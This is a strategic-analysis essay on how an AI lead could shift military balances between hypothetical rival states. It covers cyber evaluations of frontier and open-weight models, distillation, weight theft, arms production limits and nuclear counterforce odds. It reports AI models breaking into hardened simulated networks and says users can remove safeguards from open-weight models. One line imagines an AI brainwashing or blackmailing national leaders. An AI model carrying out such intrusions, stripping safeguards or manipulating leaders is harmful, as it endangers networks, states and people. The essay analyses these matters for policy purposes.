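AI could also change which military technologies can be built. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced by a century. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have been deployed, but the methods for finding it would already be 50 years ahead of those its designers had expected it to face at the end of its service life.

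This thought experiment depends entirely on the assumed factor of ten. A better sensor still needs trials at sea, and more reasoning can't shorten the wait for different seasons. Pruet and colleagues also interviewed national security leaders, many of whom saw adoption as the decisive difficulty. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Purple could respond by accelerating its own research, stealing the designs, or relying on weapons that the new sensors don't threaten.

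### Whether intelligence and speed win wars between peers

Weisiger doubts that all this would bring decisive victory over an advanced opponent, partly because some choices are unpredictable. Suppose Purple tosses a coin to choose which of two beaches to land on, and Green can defend only one. However clever Green's AI is, it will guess right half the time. Similarly, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble, because the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood its plan sooner. Weisiger argues that an AI might have found the best gamble available, but that it could still have failed.

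Weisiger also argues that a well-prepared defence can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. Even the best route through it would then involve heavy losses for the attacker. A new military AI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could find. Winning battles also does not guarantee political control, as the United States learned in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, so Orange has more to fear than Purple.

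The coin-toss argument works only while Purple can hide which beach it has chosen. If Green's sensors can detect the ships turning and its forces can reach the beach in time, Green no longer has to guess. Weisiger's scepticism about superior intelligence therefore depends on forces still being able to hide, and Geist and the believers in a transparent battlefield disagree about whether they will be.

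Weisiger, writing in November 2025 before the AISI results, named cyber as the most likely exception, but argued that precautions against human hackers would also limit AI, that AI has no reliable way across an air gap (the physical separation of a system from outside networks), and that even Russia had not disabled Ukrainian society by hacking. Zero Energy weakens the first claim, because the models beat precautions that professionals had designed, but it did not test an air gap. The Stuxnet worm did reach isolated Iranian centrifuges in the years before 2010, so air gaps are not absolute barriers, but that was a long operation against one site. The Russian example is also less reassuring now, because Russia was using expensive human experts and an attacker can now run many capable AI agents for a few hundred dollars each.

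Weisiger's argument is stronger for a long land war than for the first days of a conflict. Green might paralyse much of Purple's logistics for a week, which could decide a fight over Orange's waters if Green's ships were already there. But a week of paralysis would not let Green occupy Purple or, by itself, remove Purple's nuclear weapons.

### How far rivals trail

The best public estimate of the gap between leaders and followers also concerns cyber. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones that only their developers control. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a leading closed model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025,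 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The estimated lead depends heavily on which skill is tested and how it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, appeared in July 2026, and Import AI (2026) judged that it typically matched or trailed the leading American models on the usual tests, though with some brittleness. It was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the network once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. Measured from the first time any model completed the network, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. But in a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it did not gain full control of the target in any of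 the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20.

Leads between companies in the same country are even shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's cyber ability in the same month. This suggests that no single secret kept other companies from reaching that ability, though the match doesn't directly help Purple.

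These figures compare released models, and a state may have a better model that it hasn't released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, for example, and a government could give its armed forces the same early access. The true gap could be some months longer than the public one, or shorter if the follower is also withholding models.

### Distillation, theft and open weights

A follower can gain some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating the research by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. The reason would presumably be that American safeguards block most help with hacking, which leaves few examples to copy. If so, distillation shortens a lead in general reasoning more than in the skills that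 Green most wants to keep from Purple.

Theft would close the gap in models more completely. If Purple's spies copied the weights of Green's best model (the numbers that store what it has learned), the gap would fall to zero that day. It would open again as soon as Green trained a successor, unless Purple could steal that too or learn enough from the first copy to keep up. Purple would also need enough chips to run the stolen model.

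Rivals don't need to steal a model if its developer publishes the weights, and the developer can't then recall them or keep users from removing the safeguards. Open weights also help third countries. Orange could defend its networks with a model only months behind Green's. But downloading a model doesn't give a navy useful training data or officers who know when to trust it, so all three channels shorten a lead in AI more than a lead in military power.

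### Whether automated research would widen the gap

The opposite view is that AI will soon do AI research, so the first state to automate that research will widen its lead. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, Situational Awareness and AI 2027, for the idea that rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage.

A lead can widen in capability without widening in time, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model of growth. It grows in time only if Purple takes longer than Green to make the same advances, perhaps because Purple has fewer chips for automated researchers to use.

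AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the midpoint of the 2025 gap, 8 months, meant that the leaders could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as open models could. The midpoint of the 2026 gap, 5.5 months, makes it about 2.3 times. But if the doubling time has since fallen below about 3.2 months, open models are now further behind in capability than they were in 2025, even though they trail by less time. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the earlier trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster one, so the shorter gap in months does not rule out a widening lead.

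### Leads of 3, 9 and 24 months

The table shows what three gaps would mean. The middle column uses AISI's 4.7-month doubling. The right-hand column uses the OpenAI paper's factor of ten for weapons research and assumes that Purple gets the same acceleration once it catches up in AI. Until then, Green makes ten months of ordinary progress for every one that Purple makes, so its lead grows by nine months each month.

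| Gap in AI | Length of cyber task Green can complete, relative to Purple | Green's lead in weapons research, in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 2.25 |
| 9 months | 3.8 times | 6.75 |
| 24 months | 34 times | 18 |

The last row depends most on the assumed doubling time. With AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months, the 24-month ratio falls from 34 to 8. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't make attacks proportionally better, and progress in research isn't the same as weapons in service. If both states take equally long to turn designs into forces, the delay postpones Green's advantage without shortening it, and gives Purple warning. Purple may be able to field simple counters, such as nets, much sooner than it can copy the weapon.

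A three-month lead would mainly improve Green's chance of breaking into Purple's networks. Green could also update the software on drones it already owned, but it would gain only three months' extra production of anything new. Starting a war on the basis of this lead would be a gamble, because Green might not even know that it was ahead. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months has a range as wide as the lead itself.

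A nine-month lead is more dangerous. About eight months separated the first model to complete The Last Ones from the results on Zero Energy, so a gap of this size could leave Purple able to attack weakly defended networks while Green could reliably enter hardened ones. That advantage could decide a short campaign over Orange if Green combined it with forces already in place. Purple could reduce the danger without matching Green's AI by isolating its most important systems and keeping defenders on duty.

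With a 24-month lead, a decisive advantage becomes plausible. Green might have new sensors and weapons that Purple's engineers don't yet understand, and enough time to build some of them before Purple can copy the designs. Judging by public cyber evidence, the best Chinese open models are much less than 24 months behind. To reach a two-year lead, Green would probably need to keep its best models secret, stop theft and distillation, and keep far more computing power than Purple, all at once. Purple would also have two years to notice, and its leaders might decide that waiting was riskier than acting.

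## Counting what scarcity still limits

Green's AI could be two years ahead of Purple's without any change in Green's armed forces. To gain a military advantage from a better missile design, Green needs money, parts, a factory, and people trained to use the missiles. All of these are in limited supply, and whichever runs out first limits how fast Green can use the rest.

### From a design to an armed force

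The best-documented recent example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) reports that the United States and its allies fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in the first five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered only 620 of the newest type in all of 2025. A new interceptor has a lead time of 24 months and its rocket motor 30 months, partly because solid fuel cures slowly and qualifying a new supplier takes years. Interceptors from the Pentagon's April 2026 contract will probably not arrive before mid-2028. Small Wars Journal gives a longer delivery time of about three and a half years. These delays apply to a missile with a finished design and a running production line, so a newly designed weapon of this kind would presumably take longer.

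Adding assembly lines would not solve the problem, because one Boeing plant in Huntsville, Alabama, makes the radar seeker for every one of these interceptors, and it delivered about 650 to 700 in 2025. If Lockheed could assemble 2,000 missiles a year but Boeing could supply only 700 seekers, the army would get 700 missiles. An AI that doubled the speed of every step except seeker production would not raise that number. The Pentagon has been trying to widen these bottlenecks. *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026) describes agreements announced in August that cover Patriot and THAAD, another American missile-defence system. The target for Patriot is 2,000 a year, but only by 2030.

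Drones avoid much of this because small workshops can assemble them from commercial parts. Ukraine made about 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), while the United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports that President Zelensky has since put Ukraine's output at 10 million a year.

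Drone makers are short of skilled people and parts. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* says that one large defence company in Kyiv has more than 700 unfilled technical jobs, and that over 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022. Almost 89% of Ukrainian drone producers depend on Chinese components, and that supply has been tightening since 2023. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in drone motors, so a state can lose drone production because of refineries it doesn't control.

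Chips and electricity limit the AI itself. Green has to divide its chips between designing weapons, attacking networks, running its economy and training the next model, and it can't quickly get more. Adding electricity takes even longer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models an all-out investment boom driven by AGI, and even there, power generation takes about four years to double.

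Then soldiers have to learn to use what the factories deliver. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in most tactical revolutions, working out how to use a technology has mattered more than getting it first.

### Public budgets and private spending

According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion, or 3.1% of its national output, and China spent an estimated $336 billion, or 1.7%. If China spent the American share, its budget would be about $610 billion, and at Russia's share of 7.5%, it would be nearly $1.5 trillion. Green can therefore infer little from current budgets about what Purple could spend if it felt threatened.

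Governments also have to get the money approved. *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization* (Lopez, 2026) describes the American request for fiscal year 2027, the largest in history. The White House wanted $350 billion of it approved through an unusual budget procedure, but Defense One (2026) reported in August that none of the congressional defence committees had addressed that part. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed $1.15 trillion.

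Ukraine shows that a country can run out of money to buy weapons before it runs out of capacity to make them. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) estimates that the country's arms industry could produce $55 billion worth of weapons in 2026. Ukraine's entire military spending in 2025, including soldiers' pay, was about $84 billion, already 40% of its GDP.

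Private spending on AI is now comparable to the largest military budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 and planned $720–740 billion for the year. The planned annual total is more than twice China's military budget. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the year's total for five companies at up to $828 billion. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to data centres, leases and energy. The companies will pay that sum over many years.

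Money can't always buy capacity on time. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Green also can't turn a data centre into missiles, but it could take over the centre's computing power within days and use it to search for flaws in Purple's networks. AI spending can therefore be turned into cyber power much faster than into anything that needs a factory.

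### When a monopoly begins and ends

Suppose Green finishes a new weapon design in month 0 and has a fielding lag of 24 months. Purple copies the design in month 9 and has the same fielding lag, so it fields the weapon in month 33. Green then has the weapon to itself for nine months, from month 24 to month 33. Before that come two years in which Purple may see the weapon coming. In general:

monopoly = rival's copying time + rival's fielding lag − leader's fielding lag

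| Case | Green's fielding lag (months) | Purple's copying time (months) | Purple's fielding lag (months) | Green's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 | 9 | 24 | 9 months, from month 24 |
| Faster copying | 24 | 3 | 24 | 3 months, from month 24 |
| Slower copying | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 months, from month 24 |
| Slower fielding on both sides | 42 | 9 | 42 | 9 months, from month 42 |
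| AI-run factories on both sides | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 months, from month 6 |
| AI-run factories in Green only | 6 | 9 | 24 | 27 months, from month 6 |
| Purple builds faster | 24 | 9 | 12 | None: Purple fields the weapon 3 months before Green |

If both states have AI-run factories, Green's monopoly lasts as long as it would without them, but Purple gets little warning because Green would field the weapon before Purple had copied the design. If only Green has them, its monopoly lasts three times as long. These results depend on cutting the lag from 24 months to 6, which is a strong assumption. AI might speed up supplier checks and run machines around the clock, but it can't make rocket fuel cure faster, so Green would have to design weapons that avoid such steps. It would also have to build the factories first, perhaps in view of Purple's satellites.

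The last row is more realistic than it looks. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory can take as little as 6 to 9 months to build in China, compared with more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant is faster, at 6 to 10 months, but a Western state could still invent a weapon first and field it after a rival does. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a larger version of this possibility, in which an authoritarian state loses the race to AGI but wins the industrial race.

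Copying time depends on the weapon. Just Security reports that the United States recovered Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones from Ukrainian battlefields and built a clone within months. But the Shahed is deliberately simple, and a new submarine sensor would leave no wreckage to study. The longer Green can keep the design secret, the longer its monopoly lasts and the less warning Purple gets. If Purple has copied the design by month 9, it must know about the weapon by then, which leaves it at least 15 months to react in the starting case.

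Green would keep its lead after its monopoly ended. If each side produces 100 weapons a month once it starts, Green has 900 when Purple begins production. Two years later, Green has 3,300 and Purple 2,400. By the square law used earlier to compare drone forces, Green's force would still be almost twice as strong.

### Cost-exchange ratios

A cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to stop an attack with what the attacker spends to make it. FPRI's example from the Iran war is a $4 million Patriot interceptor fired at a $35,000 Shahed drone, a ratio of about 114 to 1. Fortune (2026) gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000 for the drone, which puts the ratio between 80 and 200 to 1. Some crews fired eight interceptors at a single drone, which raises the ratio to more than 900 to 1 at FPRI's prices.

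Firing a $4 million missile at a far less expensive drone is worth it if the drone would otherwise have destroyed a $100 million radar, but the cost ratio affects how long the defender can keep firing. By SIPRI's figures, the American military budget in 2025 was about 129 times Iran's (which official figures may understate), so the United States could have kept paying even at 114 to 1. But it ran short of missiles. In the first four days, the coalition fired about 225 Patriots a day, while Lockheed was making 1.7 a day. Against China, whose budget is more than a third of America's, the United States would run out of money too at the same ratio.

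Ukraine has reversed the ratio. Just Security prices the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts Shaheds, at about $2,500, and Ukraine's security council says interceptor drones are over 60% effective. If that means six in ten hit their target, destroying a Shahed costs about $4,200, or 12 cents for every dollar the attacker spends. Ukraine would keep this cost advantage even if Russia built more drones. In January, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day (DroneXL, 2026), and Russia's goal is 1,000. Zelensky thinks Ukraine would need 2,000 to 3,000 interceptors to counter that many, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026). At the article's price of $3,000 to $5,000 each, the interceptors would cost $6–15 million a day, against $35 million for the Shaheds.

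Interceptor drones don't replace Patriots against ballistic missiles. Lockheed is developing a simpler Patriot interceptor at half the price (Sprenger 2026, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*), but it would still cost 57 times as much as a Shahed. Green's new weapons could face either kind of defence, and Green may not know which until Purple has had time to respond.

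### How scarcity could make war more likely

Slow fielding gives Purple a long time to attack. For two years, Green's advantage consists of factories, test ranges and half-trained crews, all of which Purple can bomb or sabotage. Sprenger quotes a Lockheed executive asking whether a missile factory in Ukraine could survive in a war zone, and Green would have to ask the same about its own factories. If a single plant makes a vital part, as in Huntsville, Purple might need to destroy only one building. Purple could also use the time to disperse its forces, build decoys or negotiate, so the delay is most dangerous when Purple's leaders expect none of these to work.

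Countermeasures can strain the weaker economy. Suppose Green's annual output is 100 and Purple's is 60, and Green spends an extra 2 each year on new weapons. If countering them costs Purple twice as much, it must spend 4 a year, or 6.7% of its output. Russia's military took 20% of government spending in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country, and a Purple government facing a decade of such a burden might prefer to fight now. But if Purple's countermeasures are as cheap as Ukraine's interceptors, at 12 cents for each dollar Green spends, they cost only 0.4% of its output. An analyst therefore needs a cost-exchange ratio for the particular weapon before concluding that Purple is desperate.

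Chips and energy give states something new to fight over, above all in Taiwan. The Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, but Taiwan still makes most of the best AI chips. Taiwan spent $18.2 billion, or 2.1% of its GDP, on its armed forces in 2025 and aims to reach 5% by 2030.

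Now suppose that Orange makes the chips. Green buys 100 units of new computing power a year, 90 of them from Orange. Purple, held back by export controls, gets 10, of which 3 come from Orange. A blockade leaves Green with 10 and Purple with 7, so Green's advantage in new chips falls from 10 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. Purple doesn't have to capture a working factory to achieve this, and it probably couldn't, because chip plants depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. The blockade has a weakness, however. Green's installed chips would keep running, so Purple would bear the costs of war at once for a benefit that arrived over years. If Purple relied on Orange as heavily as Green did, it would have much less reason to try. (The same concentration could make chips a good place to verify an agreement.)

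Energy is easier to replace than Taiwanese chips, because a state can build power stations at home. But building them takes years, and in the meantime a government short of electricity for its data centres would care more about gas fields and shipping routes.

Scarcity also leaves Green with little to offer Purple in return for accepting permanent military inferiority. If Green's output of 100 grows by 3% and it gives Purple half of the growth, Purple receives 1.5 a year, or 2.5% of its own output. If Green's output instead doubled in a year, a tenth of the growth would equal a sixth of Purple's output. Such side payments also affect whether preventive war is worthwhile.

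### Whether scarcity also restrains

The opposing argument is that leaders who lack the resources for both a race and a war will choose the race. The Iran war gives this some support. Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* cites CSIS estimates that the US stock of Patriot interceptors may have fallen from 2,330 to around 800. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the United States received only 172 new ones in fiscal year 2026 and that the stock will not recover until 2029. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warns that this reduces America's readiness for a war with China in the near to medium term. A government in that position has good reason to avoid a second war.

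AI companies also need investors. Fears about their spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 in October 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A war that cut off Taiwan's chips would surely do more damage, and it could end the AI race by bankrupting some of the firms in it.

But a shortage that restrains one state can tempt another to attack. If Green's interceptor stocks are low until 2029, Purple has a reason to strike before then. States also find money when they think they have to. Russia has increased military spending every year since 2022 despite sanctions, partly by switching to large numbers of cheap weapons, and Ukraine has kept fighting under a much heavier burden.

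Scarcity also restrains only leaders who expect a long war. A Green government planning to conquer Purple would have to count its missiles. A Purple government that expected to win in a week, or to be helpless in two years, might not care that it couldn't sustain a third year of fighting. The restraint is probably weakest for the leaders most likely to start a war.

### How fast industry could expand

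All of this assumes that factories grow at roughly their usual pace. Binder argues that they might not. An AI that can do every remote job could also operate robots, and robots could build more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer hold back production. Binder uses 2017 American tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

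Binder argues that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little to slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people.

Denain and Rivière look at robot production over the next few years, assuming that ordinary managers and workers run the factories. The supply of precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, is the closest thing to a hard limit and now caps output at about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If a huge surge in demand began at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. If 10 million robots worked around the clock and each did the work of four people, they would add the equivalent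 of 40 million workers, a little over 1% of the world's labour force.

History partly supports the case for fast growth. American tank production more than quadrupled each year during the Second World War's build-up, and synthetic rubber production grew even faster, though the rubber industry took four years to build. But those were single products drawing on the rest of a large economy, and no large economy has doubled in a year. Binder would reply, fairly, that no economy has yet manufactured its own workers. The disagreement is over whether AI can automate every essential step, including chipmaking and building power stations. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects the gains to accumulate over time and accidents to reduce them.

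The intermediate scenario would no longer apply if growth stayed at around 40% a year. Output would then double in about 24 months, which is how long Green takes to field a new weapon in the starting case. Green would therefore have twice as much industry when it fielded a weapon as when it designed it, and its planners could stop treating factories and energy as fixed limits. At 10% growth, Green would have only 21% more industry after 24 months and would still have to choose between missiles, chips and power stations. The 40% threshold is approximate, and reaching it wouldn't end scarcity at once. Binder thinks that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, and even a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years at 40% growth.

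The early years of such a boom would still fit the intermediate scenario, perhaps in a harsher form. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double for the first time. If that took four years, growth would average about 19% a year. Investors would outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Green and Purple would compete hardest for chips, power and machine tools just before these became plentiful.

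Scarcity might also stop limiting one country while still fully limiting the other. Once output doubles every year, a nine-month head start gives Green about 1.7 times Purple's production, and a two-year head start gives it four times as much.

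## Testing whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Suppose Green has used its lead in AI to build new sensors, a large drone fleet and the best cyber tools in the world, and could sink Purple's navy in a week. If enough of Purple's nuclear missiles would survive an attack, Green still can't safely invade, however strong its other forces are. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI could end this protection only by making a disarming strike reliable or by providing a perfect or nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. He thinks both are unlikely.

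Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would probably make a disarming strike possible. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines. He also expects millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to infiltrate enemy territory and sabotage the weapons there. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and a few months might be enough.

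Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. But Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, the Iraqi weapons most like a nuclear deterrent, did much better than the tanks. The coalition struggled to find them despite overwhelming superiority in the air and in information, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Aschenbrenner also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

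### The odds of destroying every weapon

Suppose Purple has 100 mobile launchers and 4 missile submarines at sea, which gives Green 104 targets. If Green destroys each target with probability *p*, independently of the others, it destroys all of them with probability *p* raised to the power 104. The last column of the table adds a missile defence that stops nine in ten of the missiles Purple fires back, assuming each surviving target fires one.

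| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 104 | Average number of survivors | Chance that no missile lands, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 5.2 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 35% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 | 99% |

Green could fire more weapons at each target, but this helps only if it knows where the target is. Three independent shots, each with a 95% chance of success, would almost always destroy a launcher in a known position. But if Green has a 99% chance of locating each target, its chance of destroying all 104 can't rise above 35%, because extra shots aimed at the wrong place also miss.

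*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula for what these odds mean to a leader. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds completely, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting the attack. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Ignoring the cost of the attack, Green can expect to gain from an attack with a 0.5% chance of success only if the prize is worth about 200 times the damage from retaliation. At a 35% chance, the prize must be worth 1.8 times the damage, and at 90% only 11% of it. The formula assigns the same damage to retaliation by one launcher as by fifty, so it probably overstates how much a single surviving launcher would deter Green.

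The last column of the table also shows a weakness in Fearon's test. He considers the disarming strike and the missile defence separately and finds each out of reach, but mediocre versions of both can work together. A strike that almost never destroys everything, combined with a defence that lets one missile in ten through, leaves Green unharmed 59% of the time. Pimpale argues more generally in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that better defences let an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. The submarines reduce Green's odds, though, because if one survived and fired 16 missiles, the defence would stop them all only 19% of the time.

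Small arsenals are much easier to destroy. If Green had a 95% chance of destroying each target, it would have a 60% chance of destroying all of a ten-launcher force. Fearon uses North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's, to show that a weak state with nuclear weapons can deter a far stronger one. That is true today, but North Korea would be one of the first states to lose this protection if AI made mobile launchers easy to find.

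As with air-defence launchers, decoys increase the number of weapons Green needs. With nine convincing decoys for each of Purple's 100 launchers, firing three missiles at every object takes 3,000 missiles instead of 300. An AI that recognised nine in ten of the decoys would reduce this to 570, but it must also avoid dismissing any real launchers. If it had an independent 1% chance of mistaking each real launcher for a decoy, Green would have only a 37% chance of attacking them all.

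All these figures assume independence, which would not hold if the forces shared a command system. Suppose every launcher and submarine waits for an order through the same system, and Green has a 30% chance of disabling it. Green then has at least a 30% chance of avoiding immediate retaliation, even though the table gives only 0.5% at 0.95 per target. Doubling the number of launchers would barely help Purple. Mobile missiles are especially vulnerable to this problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) explains that a missile in a fixed silo needs only the order to fire, while a mobile one also needs to be told where, when and how to move, and needs new aiming data when it arrives.

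Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. If all of Green's weapons share targeting software that has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw, Green's chance of success can't exceed 80%. Fearon adds that disabling a command system would probably work only temporarily. Green would still have to destroy Purple's weapons or overthrow its government before Purple restored contact.

### Whether AI could find the weapons

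Fearon doubts that Green could know which row of the table applied to it. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and Green can't rehearse it against Purple's real forces. To be 95% confident of missing fewer than 1 target in 1,000, Green would need about 3,000 realistic trials with no failures. AI could run millions of simulations, but they would all include any mistakes Green had made about Purple.

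Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who expects AI to help hiders more than finders, makes a more technical argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To find Purple's weapons, Green must combine satellite images, radar, sonar and intercepted signals into one picture (sensor fusion). Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains two obstacles Geist sees.

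The first is unreliable data. Purple can plant false signals and sensors can fail, so Green needs some theory of which reports to ignore. More data can't supply that theory, because Green would also have to decide whether to trust the new data. In a 2023 NPR interview, Geist said that a bigger computer can't make up for missing knowledge.

The second obstacle is the amount of computation required. Suppose a satellite sees 20 vehicles, loses them under cloud, and sees 20 vehicles an hour later. There are more than two billion billion ways to match the first set with the second. Good methods can find the best match without trying every possibility, but the problem can become far harder with more snapshots and more kinds of sensor. Geist concludes that some versions would take too long to solve on any computer.

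Lin, who admires the book, notes that this result applies only to the worst cases, and that approximate answers often take much less computing. Unreliable data therefore seems the stronger argument, since faster computing doesn't fix it. But approximate answers are less useful here than in most of warfare, because information that is 99% right still gives Green only a 35% chance of destroying every target.

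The Yale strategist Paul Bracken (2026) is more worried. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, he writes that nobody could reliably track moving targets until quite recently, but that AI combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones now makes it possible to track and destroy them, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that let car insurers learn how each customer drives. The analogy makes tracking look easier than it is, because drivers install the app willingly to get a discount while a launcher's crew is trying to hide, though crews still have routines that an AI could learn.

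Historical evidence partly supports Bracken. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States had important and underrated success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. This record weakens any claim that hiding such forces is easy. It also shows that a vulnerable force doesn't make war inevitable, since the United States never used this advantage to attack.

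Purple would also respond. Lin calls it absurd to expect a nuclear state to watch passively as its forces become easier to find. Purple knows its own forces better than Green does, so it can test ways of hiding them against a simulated attack. Geist thinks AI would help most with this work. Purple could even choose each launcher's route at random so that Green's AI couldn't predict it, though the AI might still detect the launcher on the move.

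A state has to field its countermeasures before its rival's new weapon is ready. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that states take so long to modify strategic weapons that they might not keep up if AI accelerated science. America began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. In the starting case of the fielding calculation above, Purple has at least 15 months between learning of Green's design and facing the finished weapon. That might be long enough to build decoys and change patrol routes, but not to design a quieter submarine. A state that depends on one or two submarines at sea is therefore more vulnerable than one that can disperse 100 launchers.

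### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

The arithmetic of the disarming strike also applies to a missile defence on its own. If Purple fires 100 missiles and Green has a 99% chance of stopping each one, Green has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. Aschenbrenner's answer is to build thousands of interceptors per missile. At $4 million each, the price of a Patriot, a thousand interceptors for each of 100 missiles would cost $400 billion, which is more than China's yearly military budget. Interceptors able to stop intercontinental missiles would probably cost more. Aschenbrenner makes this part of his claim conditional on an industrial explosion. Green couldn't afford such a defence without one, but the intermediate scenario may already be ending by the time an industrial explosion is under way.

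Purple can also make interception harder. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit, both of which can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys to accompany them. Purple could also deliver a bomb without using a missile. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over long distances. Purple might hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small ones into Green's cities along the routes drug traffickers use.

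These alternatives are Fearon's strongest reply to Aschenbrenner, because Purple needs only one of them to work. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail Purple's leaders, though he thinks everyone might then have more pressing problems than nuclear weapons.

### Whether isolated networks are still safe

Fearon relies on air gaps to protect nuclear systems from hacking. He would use strong encryption and printed tables of random codes to protect the radio links that have to remain. He wrote this in September 2025, before AI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

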